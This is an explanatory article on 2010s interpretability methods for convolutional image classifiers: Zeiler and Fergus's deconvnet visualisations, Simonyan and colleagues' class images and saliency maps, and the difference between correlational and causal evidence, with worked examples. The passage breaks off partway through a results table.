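# Activation visualisation and saliency maps for deep networks in the 2010s

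## Why researchers turned to pictures of network activity, and what "correlational" means

Activation visualisation and saliency maps are two ways to inspect a trained neural network. Activation visualisation produces pictures of the inputs that make a chosen part of the network respond strongly. A saliency map shows how much each pixel of a single input matters to the network's output. Both became common between 2013 and 2015, soon after neural networks had overtaken other programs at recognising objects in photographs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) traced the activity of inner layers back to patterns of pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) measured how sensitive a network's output is to each pixel of an image. Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei then coloured the letters of a text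 by the state of a memory cell in a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time.

These methods required little computation, and researchers could apply them to very large networks. They did not show whether a pattern in such a picture helps produce the network's output or merely accompanies it.

### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes an image and outputs a score for each class it can recognise, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". The standard example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They entered a version of it in that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The correct label was not among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the second-best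 entry.

AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels and all three colours. At one position of the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter four pixels and repeats the calculation. The grid of results from one filter is a feature map, and each position in it is a unit, or neuron. A unit's value for a given image is its activation.

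Next, the ReLU, or max(x, 0), keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Max pooling then shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood of units, which makes the result less dependent on a pattern's exact position.

The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's feature maps in the same way, and so on through five convolutional layers, three of them with pooling. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer. The final layer produces 1,000 class scores, also called logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by dividing exp(S) for each class score S by the sum of exp(S) over all classes.

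Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training adjusts them by backpropagation, the procedure that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. It has two passes:

- In the forward pass, the network computes its output for a training example, and a formula measures the error E against the correct answer.
- In the backward pass, the chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of E for every weight, starting at the output and working down. Let y_i be the activation of unit i, x_j the weighted sum arriving at unit j in the next layer, and w_ji the weight between them. Then ∂E/∂w_ji = ∂E/∂x_j · y_i. To continue one layer further down, the procedure adds up the contributions from all the units that i feeds into: ∂E/∂y_i = Σ_j ∂E/∂x_j · w_ji.

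Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Krizhevsky and colleagues repeated this over 1.2 million images for five to six days on two graphics cards.

The backward pass used to train a network can also produce a saliency map, as Ali Abdalla explains in The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition*. Training takes derivatives with respect to the weights, while computing a saliency map means holding the weights fixed and taking the derivative of a class score with respect to the pixels.

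### From reading weights to making pictures

In 1986 a researcher could still understand a network by looking at its weights. Rumelhart and two colleagues trained one to detect whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its midpoint, and they could explain its solution completely. The network has two hidden units (units between input and output) and fourteen weights. For each hidden unit, inputs at mirror positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern adds up to zero and leaves both hidden units off. The output unit then comes on because it has a positive bias (a constant added to its sum). Within each half of the row, the three weights have relative sizes of 1, 2 and 4, so an asymmetrical pattern never adds up to zero. It switches on one of the hidden units, which suppresses the output.

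A larger network stored two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Its input was a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and its output was the relative. The weights showed that one hidden unit mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. The network also correctly answered the four facts that the researchers had left out of its training.

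*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a history and survey of the field, calls this arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how a network computes its output. During the 1990s other researchers automated the work. They extracted a set of rules or a decision tree from a network, often after pruning it. The number of rules grew with the size of the network, until people could no longer make sense of them.

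AlexNet, with 60 million parameters and 650,000 units, was far beyond that size. Its deeper filters were also hard to display. A first-layer filter can be shown as a small picture because its weights apply to the colours of pixels, but a second-layer filter in AlexNet has weights for 48 feature maps, which cannot be directly shown as an image. Zeiler and Fergus observed that visualisation had mostly stopped at the first layer for this reason. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, also points to the inputs, since a single pixel means little, whereas simpler models use variables such as age or heart rate.

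At the same time, researchers were changing how they used models. According to Mueller and colleagues, they had formerly built a new model for each study, usually a more transparent one. After 2012 many groups worked with the same few large networks, so the whole field had reason to ask what those networks encoded.

Two papers from 2009 had already supplied the main ideas. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to know what a unit beyond the first layer responds to. The obvious method is to search a dataset for the images that activate the unit most, called its top-activating examples, but they saw several problems with it. It is unclear how many images to keep or how to determine what they have in common, and the unit may respond to only part of each image.

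Their alternative was activation maximisation, which builds an artificial image:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and the condition fixes the overall magnitude of the pixel values. The procedure starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to them, moves them a step in that direction, rescales the image, and repeats until the activation stops rising. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks were small and had learned without labels, from 28×28-pixel digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. Zeiler and Fergus later objected that a single best image gives no information about a unit's invariances, meaning how far the input can vary while the unit keeps responding.

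Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a single decision by a two-class model as the gradient of the class probability p at the input, ∇p(x₀). The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how fast. In their most realistic test, a model predicted from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic had positive gradients. Epoxides tend to make molecules mutagenic but do not have this effect in steroids, and the gradients were consistent with this known exception, lying just below zero for steroids.

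These classifiers were not deep networks, but Baehrens and colleagues had already found a weakness that deep networks share. The predicted probability can peak at the centre of a cluster of similar data points. The gradient is zero there, so it provides no explanation at a point where the model is most certain.

### Correlational and causal evidence

Mueller and colleagues describe the typical methods of the early 2010s as scalable, relatively fast and correlational. Correlational evidence shows that an activation or output is associated with some pattern in the input. Causal evidence comes from changing one thing in the network or its input and observing the effect.

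For the inner parts of a network, they measure causal influence by the indirect effect. Take an input x, an inner component z and some measure m of the output, such as the score for "pomeranian". In a normal run, z takes its natural value z₁. The experimenter then runs the network again on the same input, forces z to another value z₂ (often zero), and lets everything downstream follow from that. The indirect effect is the difference between the two runs:

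IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets, as opposed to one that happens to occur.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what interventions would do. Researchers studying a neural network can intervene more easily than an epidemiologist can, because they can set any unit to any value, but doing this for every unit takes a lot of computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) explains that interventions need one forward pass per component, and that a complete account of n interacting components needs 2ⁿ. Switching off each of AlexNet's units in turn would take 650,000 forward passes for a single photograph, whereas the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues takes one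 backward pass.

A single example shows how much depends on the kind of evidence. In the fourth layer of their network, Zeiler and Fergus found a feature map whose strongest activations came from dog faces. Suppose a photograph of a pomeranian activates one unit of that map. A researcher might then make any of these claims:

- **The unit fires when dog faces are present.** To check this, the researcher runs many images through the network and records the activations. The claim can be true even if no later layer makes use of the unit. It can also be true because the unit responds to something that usually comes with a dog face, such as a texture of fur.
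- **The output would change slightly if these pixels changed slightly.** This is what the gradient of the class score measures. The claim relates pixels to output and does not mention the unit, so the influence of the face may run entirely through other units.
- **The output changes when the unit is switched off.** Here the researcher sets the unit to zero and compares the scores, which gives the indirect effect for z₂ = 0. If the score fell from 12 to 11, the effect would be 1 for that photograph. The result does not show what makes the unit fire.

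Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain that even a successful switching-off experiment supports only a claim about the effect of that intervention on the inputs tested. It does not show that the unit is the only mechanism, because other routes through the network may produce the same behaviour. Confusion between levels of evidence is still common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had established.

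### Whether a gradient is only correlational

The label "correlational" fits some early methods better than others. It fits top-activating examples, because the researcher observes the network without changing anything. Gradients are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about whether the label fits them.

Joshi and colleagues place feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, at the level of association because it observes the system without manipulating it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, likewise hold that all gradient-based methods compute associational quantities. They argue that these quantities become causal only under assumptions about how the data arise, and that authors rarely state these assumptions and data satisfy them even less often.

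In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) classify the gradient differently. If one pixel of an image is raised by a small amount ε and all the others are held fixed, the change in the output divided by ε approaches the partial derivative as ε shrinks towards zero. They therefore treat the gradient as a special case of an individual causal effect, provided that the inputs do not cause one another. They consider this assumption reasonable for images, because a person can paint over one part of a picture without altering the pixels next to it.

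Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is how the network's output changes when someone edits the pixels. The network's formula is fully known, so answering this requires no assumptions about the world, and the gradient gives the exact answer for very small edits. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this as a plain fact. For this question, "correlational" understates what a gradient shows. The second question is what would have happened if the dog in front of the camera had looked different. Many pixels would then have changed together, so answering it requires the assumptions that Sarpong and Commey have in mind.

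Gradients can mislead people who use them to predict the effect of large changes. If the score for "pomeranian" rises with the strength of the face pattern until that strength reaches 1, and then stays level, the gradient is zero in a photograph where the strength is 2. Yet removing the face would bring the score down to its minimum. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn of such flat regions, and also of interactions between inputs. If an output is the product of two inputs and both are zero, each derivative is zero, although raising both inputs together would change the output. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of research on the inner structure of networks, gives the general rule that an explanation from gradients is only as valid as the local linear approximation behind it.

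A gradient with respect to pixels also doesn't show the steps between the image and the score. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that saliency maps can reveal sensitivity without explaining mechanism. The backward pass goes through every layer, but the finished map holds only one value per pixel. If the map is bright on the pomeranian's face, the dog-face unit may have contributed to the score, or the effect may have come through other units.

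## Observing what excites a unit: the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus

Zeiler and Fergus examined the units that a saliency map leaves out. To find which pattern of pixels had caused a particular activation, they used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to trace the activation back through the layers to the image. Zeiler had helped develop deconvnets in 2011 to learn features from unlabelled images. In the 2013 work, the deconvnet does no learning and reuses the filters of a trained classifier.

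### How the deconvnet works

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass. A researcher runs an image through the network and keeps all the activations. At every max-pooling step, the researcher also records which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. The researcher then chooses one activation, sets every other activation in its layer to zero, and passes the result down through the network. Each layer involves up to three steps:

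- Unpooling: Max pooling discards values, so nobody can reverse it exactly. The deconvnet puts each value back at the position recorded in the switch and fills the other positions with zeros.
- Rectification: The deconvnet applies a ReLU to the signal. Activations in the forward pass are never negative after the ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed activations to have the same property.
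- Filtering: The deconvnet uses the transposed filter, which sends a unit's value back to the positions that fed into it in the forward pass, multiplied by the same weights. Where contributions from several units overlap, they add up.

These steps repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the filtering step as:

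R_c = Σ_k L_k * F̃_kc

Here L_k is feature map k of the upper layer, and R_c is the reconstruction of feature map c in the layer below. F̃_kc is the grid of weights between the two maps, flipped vertically and horizontally, and * is convolution, a sliding weighted sum. Yu and colleagues also apply the procedure to fully connected layers by treating each one as a convolutional layer whose filters are as large as the feature maps beneath it.

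### A one-dimensional example

A filter with the weights (1, −1) slides along a row of five pixels with the values (0, 3, 1, 2, 5). At each position, it subtracts the right-hand pixel from the left-hand one, so it responds where brightness drops from left to right.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Forward: apply the filter | (−3, 2, −1, −3) |
| Forward: ReLU | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Forward: max pooling in pairs | (2, 0); the switch for the 2 points to the second position |
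| Keep the top activation, set the rest to zero | (2, 0) |
| Backward: unpool | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Backward: rectify | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Backward: apply the transposed filter | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |

The last step sends the 2 back to the two pixels it came from, multiplied by 1 for the left pixel and by −1 for the right. The reconstruction is the filter's shape, scaled by the activation and placed where the filter fired.

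The reconstruction differs from the input pixels, which were 3 and 1 at those positions. The brightest pixel, the 5, does not show up in it because brightness rises towards that pixel. The input (0, 9, 7, 8, 9) would produce the same reconstruction, since its largest drop is also 2 and occurs in the same place.

Rectification changes nothing in this example because the signal is already positive. In a deeper network, the filtering step of one layer can pass negative values to the next. If the values (2, −2) arrived from above, the deconvnet would keep the 2 and set the −2 to zero.

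Unlike the deconvolutional network, backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU gave zero in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus also tried this rule and found the pictures much less clear. Under the rule they chose, the image affects the reconstruction only through the size of the starting activation and the positions of the switches. Clear pictures are easier to interpret, but their clarity is not evidence that they match what the network computed.

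### The nine strongest activations of each feature map

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to their own modified version of AlexNet. For each feature map, they took the nine strongest activations across the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and projected each one separately down to pixels. Next to the reconstructions they printed the patches of the photographs that had caused the activations. They published these displays for a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5, and described a progression:

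- Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours.
- Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text.
- Layer 4 was more specific to particular classes, with feature maps for dog faces and birds' legs.
- Layer 5 responded to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

Part of this progression follows from the architecture. Each unit depends on a limited square of the image, and the squares are larger in deeper layers. In the copy of AlexNet that Yu and colleagues trained, the square is 11 pixels wide in the first layer, 47 in the second and 151 in the fifth. A unit in the second layer could therefore respond to an entire keyboard only if the keyboard fit within a 47-pixel square.

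For one feature map in layer 5, the nine patches appeared to have little in common, but in the reconstructions the grass in the background stood out and the foreground objects were faint. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the map responds to grass. A researcher who had only the top-activating photographs, without the deconvnet's reconstructions, would probably have missed this. Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of three photographs with a grey square to check that activity fell when the pattern was hidden, but the feature maps they tested responded to a dog's face, text on a car and human faces, so only the pictures support the grass interpretation.

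Displaying nine activations instead of one also gave some idea of how far the input can vary while a feature map keeps responding. Zeiler and Fergus tested this more directly by shifting, resizing and rotating five images by varying amounts and measuring how much the activations changed. Small changes had a dramatic effect on the first layer and a smaller effect on the top feature layer. The class probabilities were stable under shifts and resizing, but generally not under rotation. This test gives causal evidence, though from only five images.

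A picture of one activation does not show what the units of a layer do together, a general shortcoming that Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged. Yu and colleagues instead reconstructed images from all the activations of a layer at once. They compared AlexNet, which has eight layers of weights, with the more accurate sixteen-layer VGG network. In the four photographs they showed for this comparison, AlexNet's last convolutional layer kept more of the background, which they argued often interferes with its predictions.

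In another of their photographs, from the class "mousetrap", the reconstruction from VGG's last layer retained a mouse's head. Yu and colleagues attributed this to mice and mousetraps often appearing together in images. This is plausible, but they reported no test in which they removed the mouse and measured the score for "mousetrap".

### Following features through training

Zeiler and Fergus also used the deconvnet to observe how features develop. At eight points during training, they found the image that activated a feature map most strongly and projected that activation down to pixels. The lower layers settled within a few epochs (passes through the training set), but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus took this as a reason to train networks to full convergence, and trained their own for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

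The exact timing is less certain than the general pattern. The published pictures come from epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64, and do not show what happened between 40 and 64. Zeiler and Fergus also lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) by hand whenever the validation error stopped falling, and a different schedule might have changed the timing.

Sudden jumps in these pictures also need careful interpretation, because they occur when a different image becomes the one that activates the feature map most strongly. If two images activate a feature map at 10.0 and 9.9, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order and change the picture completely, even though the feature map has hardly changed.

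### Redesigning AlexNet from its pictures

While training their network, Zeiler and Fergus saw from the displays that a few first-layer filters dominated the others. They therefore scaled down any convolutional filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1, bringing that value back to 0.1.

Zeiler and Fergus then examined AlexNet's first two layers and found two problems. The first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns, but to few in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that its filters move 4 pixels at each step. Aliasing occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, so a false, coarser one appears instead. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, sampled every 4 pixels, look the same as stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. Sampling every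 2 pixels avoids this error.

Zeiler and Fergus replaced the 11 by 11 filters with 7 by 7 filters and reduced the stride from 4 to 2. The pictures of the second layer became cleaner, the artefacts disappeared, and accuracy improved. The table below gives the error of single networks on the validation images. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among the five highest.

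| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (replication) | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network, layers 6 and 7 halved to 2,048 units each | 40.2% | 17.6% |
| Redesigned network, layers 6 and 7 doubled to 8,192 units each | 38.8% | 17.0% |
| Redesigned network, more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The redesigned network was clearly better than AlexNet, but it is unclear whether the pictures were responsible, because Zeiler and Fergus did not test changes chosen without them. The last row of their table suggests that such changes could also help. Increasing layers 3 to 5 from 384, 384 and 256 feature maps to 512, 1,024 and 512 lowered the top-5 error by another half a point, though this change was not based on the pictures.

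Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) later confirmed in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* that extra width helps on its own. They changed only the number of filters in a close relative of AlexNet, using smaller images. Doubling the width raised top-1 accuracy from 47.1% to 53.3%, but going beyond three times the original width added little.

Besides changing the filter size and stride in layer 1, Zeiler and Fergus increased the stride in layer 2 from 1 to 2 and connected layers 3 to 5 fully to the feature maps beneath them. Krizhevsky and colleagues had left out some of these connections to split AlexNet between two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus reported no network with only one of these changes, so their results do not show how much of the 1.6-point improvement came from removing the aliasing.

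A smaller stride may also help because it makes the feature maps in the deeper layers larger. Mishkin and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the size of the input image, but that most of this gain disappeared when they adjusted the first layer to keep its pooled feature maps the same size. They concluded that larger feature maps in the deeper layers matter more than finer detail in the image, and that a smaller stride has roughly the same effect as a larger image.

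This explanation only partly fits the redesigned network. Its first layer produces feature maps of 110 by 110 positions, compared with 55 by 55 in AlexNet. But the larger stride in its second layer reduces them to 26 by 26, about the same as AlexNet's 27 by 27.

Other papers justified the smaller stride without referring to pictures. In *OverFeat*, Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013) also chose a stride of 2 instead of 4, reasoning that a larger stride makes a network faster but less accurate. Fergus was also in this group, so its choice is not independent evidence that researchers would have found the change without the pictures. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) adopted the smaller filters and stride because they had improved results on ImageNet, and used a stride of 2 in the second layer to limit computing time.

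Methods unrelated to visualisation brought comparable or larger gains in the same period. Zeiler and Fergus reached a top-5 test error of 14.8% by combining six networks. Andrew Howard reached 13.5% with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

Still, the pictures probably saved some work. An eight-layer network has many settings, and with training runs of about 12 days, few groups could try them all. The pictures gave Zeiler and Fergus a specific reason to start with the first layer.

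### What top-activating examples leave out

Nine images out of 50,000 are less than 0.02% of the dataset, and they all come from the extreme end of a feature map's range. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that they may represent only one of several kinds of pattern that a unit responds to.

Displays of the nine images that most activate a unit also don't show how selective the unit is. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) ranks images by how strongly they activate a unit and plots the activations in that order. Some units respond to almost all images, while others respond strongly to a few and hardly at all to the rest. The top nine can look the same in both cases.

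Images slightly further down the ranking can be quite different from those at the top. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) presents a method for automatically writing short descriptions of what units respond to. Its appendix shows random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for some of the most interpretable units in two networks. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider ranges showed only slightly related concepts. Descriptions of simple features such as colours fitted the wider ranges better.

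This is partly because each class makes up only 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images, so even a perfect pomeranian detector would have few pomeranians to detect.

Weaker activations would matter little if they had no influence on the output, but together they have most of it. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each feature map of a later network, ResNet-50, to zero in turn. For every validation image, they measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, the error measure used in training. They then calculated what share of the total change came from the images that activated the feature map most strongly:

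| Images included, from the strongest activation down | Share of the feature map's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 images (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 15 therefore mattered more than eight times as much as an average image, but 15 images are too few to make up much of the total. The calculation adds up the sizes of all changes, whether they help or harm the network, so many tiny effects can outweigh a few big ones. Even so, a researcher who looks only at the top images can miss an entire role. For example, one feature map in ResNet-50 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but it also responded, less strongly, to dogs and similar animals.

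Top-activating examples also do not show what suppresses a unit. Neuroscientists face the same problem with living neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studied neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using a model that predicts each neuron's response to an image. The study used this model to screen 1.2 million photographs for those that would activate a neuron most and those that would push its activity furthest below the normal level. Many neurons in the visual cortex are excited by one distinct pattern and suppressed by another, so the most activating images alone would capture only half of the range. In an artificial network, the ReLU sets all negative values to zero, but a researcher can still examine the values before that step.

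The dataset and the selection of feature maps also limit what the visualisations can show. If a feature map responds to something absent from ImageNet, its top nine images will show the nearest substitute. Layers 3 to 5 of the redesigned network have 1,024 feature maps in total, and Zeiler and Fergus describe only a few. They chose the displayed maps at random, which protects against selecting only the clearest ones, but they did not report how many of the maps had an obvious interpretation.

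They also wrote the labels after looking at the pictures, and did not test whether other people would choose the same ones. Later studies often asked outside raters whether a label fits a unit's top-activating images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall, here the share of strongly activating images that fit the label. If a unit responds only to pomeranians, the label "animal" fits all of its top images, even though most animals do not activate it.

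Their alternative is the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across the whole dataset. Measuring this is expensive because someone has to check every image. They estimated the cost at about $600 for one unit and one label, with three raters per image.

The raters in their trial were also wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, that error rate produces roughly 6,500 false reports of the concept and about 43 correct ones. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the total cost about 150-fold by showing raters mainly the most informative images and statistically correcting for their errors.

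Some researchers have since replaced the human judge with a model but kept the small sample. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, classifies a unit as responding to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. It uses the 20 images, out of 50,000, with the highest average activation.

Such judgements can be wrong even when the images are accurate. A well-known unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers long treated it as a standard example of a polysemantic unit, which responds to several apparently unrelated patterns. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that they misread this and similar units, partly because their interpretability tools were weak. Cammarata thinks the unit responds to a V shape common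 to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The computer scientist Chris Potts considers Cammarata's wider argument little more than a hunch. Researchers could test the two interpretations of this unit by showing the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

Even a correct label describes only what activates a unit, not what the unit contributes to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore consider both the passages of text that activate a unit most and the unit's effect on the model's output when they select units in language models.

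## Differentiating the class score: the class images and saliency maps of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman

Zeiler and Fergus started from a unit inside the network, whereas Simonyan and colleagues started from the output. They differentiated a class score with respect to the pixels and used the result to make class images, which are artificial pictures with a high score for a chosen class, such as "pomeranian", and saliency maps of individual photographs.

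They made both kinds of picture with one network, a slightly narrower version of AlexNet. Its top-5 error on ImageNet's validation images was 17.7%, slightly lower than AlexNet's.

### The class image

To make a class image, Simonyan and colleagues searched for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S_c(I) is the score of class c, and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squares of all pixel values. The constant λ sets how heavily large pixel values count against the image. The method is activation maximisation applied to a class score, with this penalty in place of the fixed overall magnitude that Erhan and colleagues had used. The search also starts from an image of zeros instead of random pixels. Before training, the researchers had subtracted the average training image from every photograph, so an image of zeros represents that average. In its simplest form, each step keeps the weights fixed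 and moves the pixels a small distance η in the direction that raises the whole expression:

I ← I + η(∂S_c/∂I − 2λI)

At the end, the researchers added the average image back for display.

A linear classifier shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the score is S_c(I) = w·I + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Without a penalty, the score can rise without limit as the pixel values grow. With the penalty, the maximum is where the derivative w − 2λI equals zero, which gives I = w/(2λ). The class image is then a picture of the weights, and λ only sets its contrast. A deep network has no single set of weights to display this way, so the class image serves as a substitute. However, the search finds only a local maximum, so a different starting image might lead to a different picture.

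Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score instead of the probability because a class can become more probable without any change in its own score. Suppose there are only two classes, "pomeranian" with a score of 2 and "tennis ball" with a score of 0. The softmax gives "pomeranian" a probability of 88%. Raising its score to 3 increases the probability to 95%, but so does lowering the score of "tennis ball" to −1. An image that maximises the probability may therefore consist largely of features that suppress other classes, with little that resembles a pomeranian. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear.

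Training with labels made the method easier to apply, because each class had its own output unit and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman knew which one to maximise. In a network trained without labels, researchers first had to use a separate set of labelled images to find the unit for a given class.

Each step in generating a class image changes the pixels and raises the class score, so the link between the image and the score is causal. But the final image is unlike any photograph in the training data. It shows one pattern that is enough for a high score, and the network may rely on other patterns when it classifies real photographs. Simonyan and colleagues also noted that a single class image combines different aspects of how the class looks, so it does not show which aspect matters in a given photograph.

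### The saliency map

For the saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, S_c(I) = w·I + b. If pixel i increases by 1, the score changes by w_i, whatever the rest of the image contains. The size of each weight therefore measures the importance of its pixel.

In a deep network, the effect of a pixel depends on all the others. Close to a given photograph I₀, however, a linear function approximates the score. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

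S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The derivatives w now take the place of the linear classifier's weights, and one backward pass computes them all.

A network with two pixels and two hidden units shows the calculation:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
S = 3h₁ + h₂

For the image (2, 1), the forward pass gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 0 and S = 9. In the backward pass, the signal stops at h₂ because its ReLU received a negative value, −1. The deconvnet's backward pass differs only in this rule for ReLUs. The derivative through h₁ is 3 · 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 · (−1) = −3 for x₂. The saliency map uses absolute values, so it shows 6 and 3.

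Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 increases the score to 9.6, exactly as the derivative predicts. The prediction can fail for large changes. If x₂ rises from 1 to 5, the linear approximation gives a score of 9 − 3 · 4 = −3, but the actual score is 3, because h₁ switches off and h₂ switches on.

In a colour photograph, each pixel has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value:

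M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

Here i and j give the pixel's position, and k is the colour. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the map shows 0.7 at that pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made each published map by averaging ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of the same photograph.

Taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, explain why this can still make a clearer picture. The derivatives for a ball are negative if it is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one. In a dataset of handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative and worth keeping. Smilkov and colleagues also found that a few pixels have much larger derivatives than the rest. Unless the display caps these values, for example at the 99th percentile,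 the map may look almost entirely black.

Because these saliency maps use the class score instead of the probability, they can highlight pixels that do not help the network distinguish one class from another. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, for example, and a pixel that raises all their scores equally is bright on the map for "pomeranian". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe the pixel-level maps for different classes as nearly identical. However, their example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, uses guided backpropagation, which also discards negative signals on the backward pass, so it does not show how similar the original saliency maps are.

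### Locating objects in the ImageNet contest

Simonyan and colleagues expected the brightest pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet contest, ILSVRC-2013. In its localisation task, a program names up to five classes for each image and draws a box for each class. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an answer is correct if the class is right and the box matches one that people have drawn around an object of that class. Two boxes match if they share more than half of the area they cover together.

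Simonyan and colleagues could not simply draw a box around the bright pixels, because a saliency map may capture only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. They therefore used the map as a starting point for a segmentation by colour:

1. Take the pixels above the 95% quantile of the map, its brightest 5%, as samples of the object.
2. Take the pixels below the 30% quantile as samples of the background.
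3. Fit a statistical model of colour to each set of samples.
4. Use GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, to assign every pixel to object or background. It considers how well the pixel's colour fits each model and tends to keep neighbouring pixels of similar colour together.
5. Keep the largest connected region of object pixels and draw a box around it.

They repeated this for each of the five highest-scoring classes, and the top-5 error was 46.4%. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists only one other entry for this task, OverFeat, which won with an error of 29.9%. OverFeat had learned from training images with boxes, whereas the network of Simonyan and colleagues had learned only from class labels. Their entry from the previous year, which learned from boxes but didn't use a deep network, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

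A correct localisation answer needs the right class as well as the right box, and the team's classification had improved much more than its localisation. The improvement from 50.0% to 46.4% therefore doesn't show that saliency maps located objects better than the older system. The table gives each entry's localisation success rate divided by its classification success rate. This estimates how often the box was right when the class was right, assuming that each team used the same class predictions in both tasks.

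| Entry | Learned from boxes | Top-5 classification error | Top-5 localisation error | Box right when class right (estimate) |
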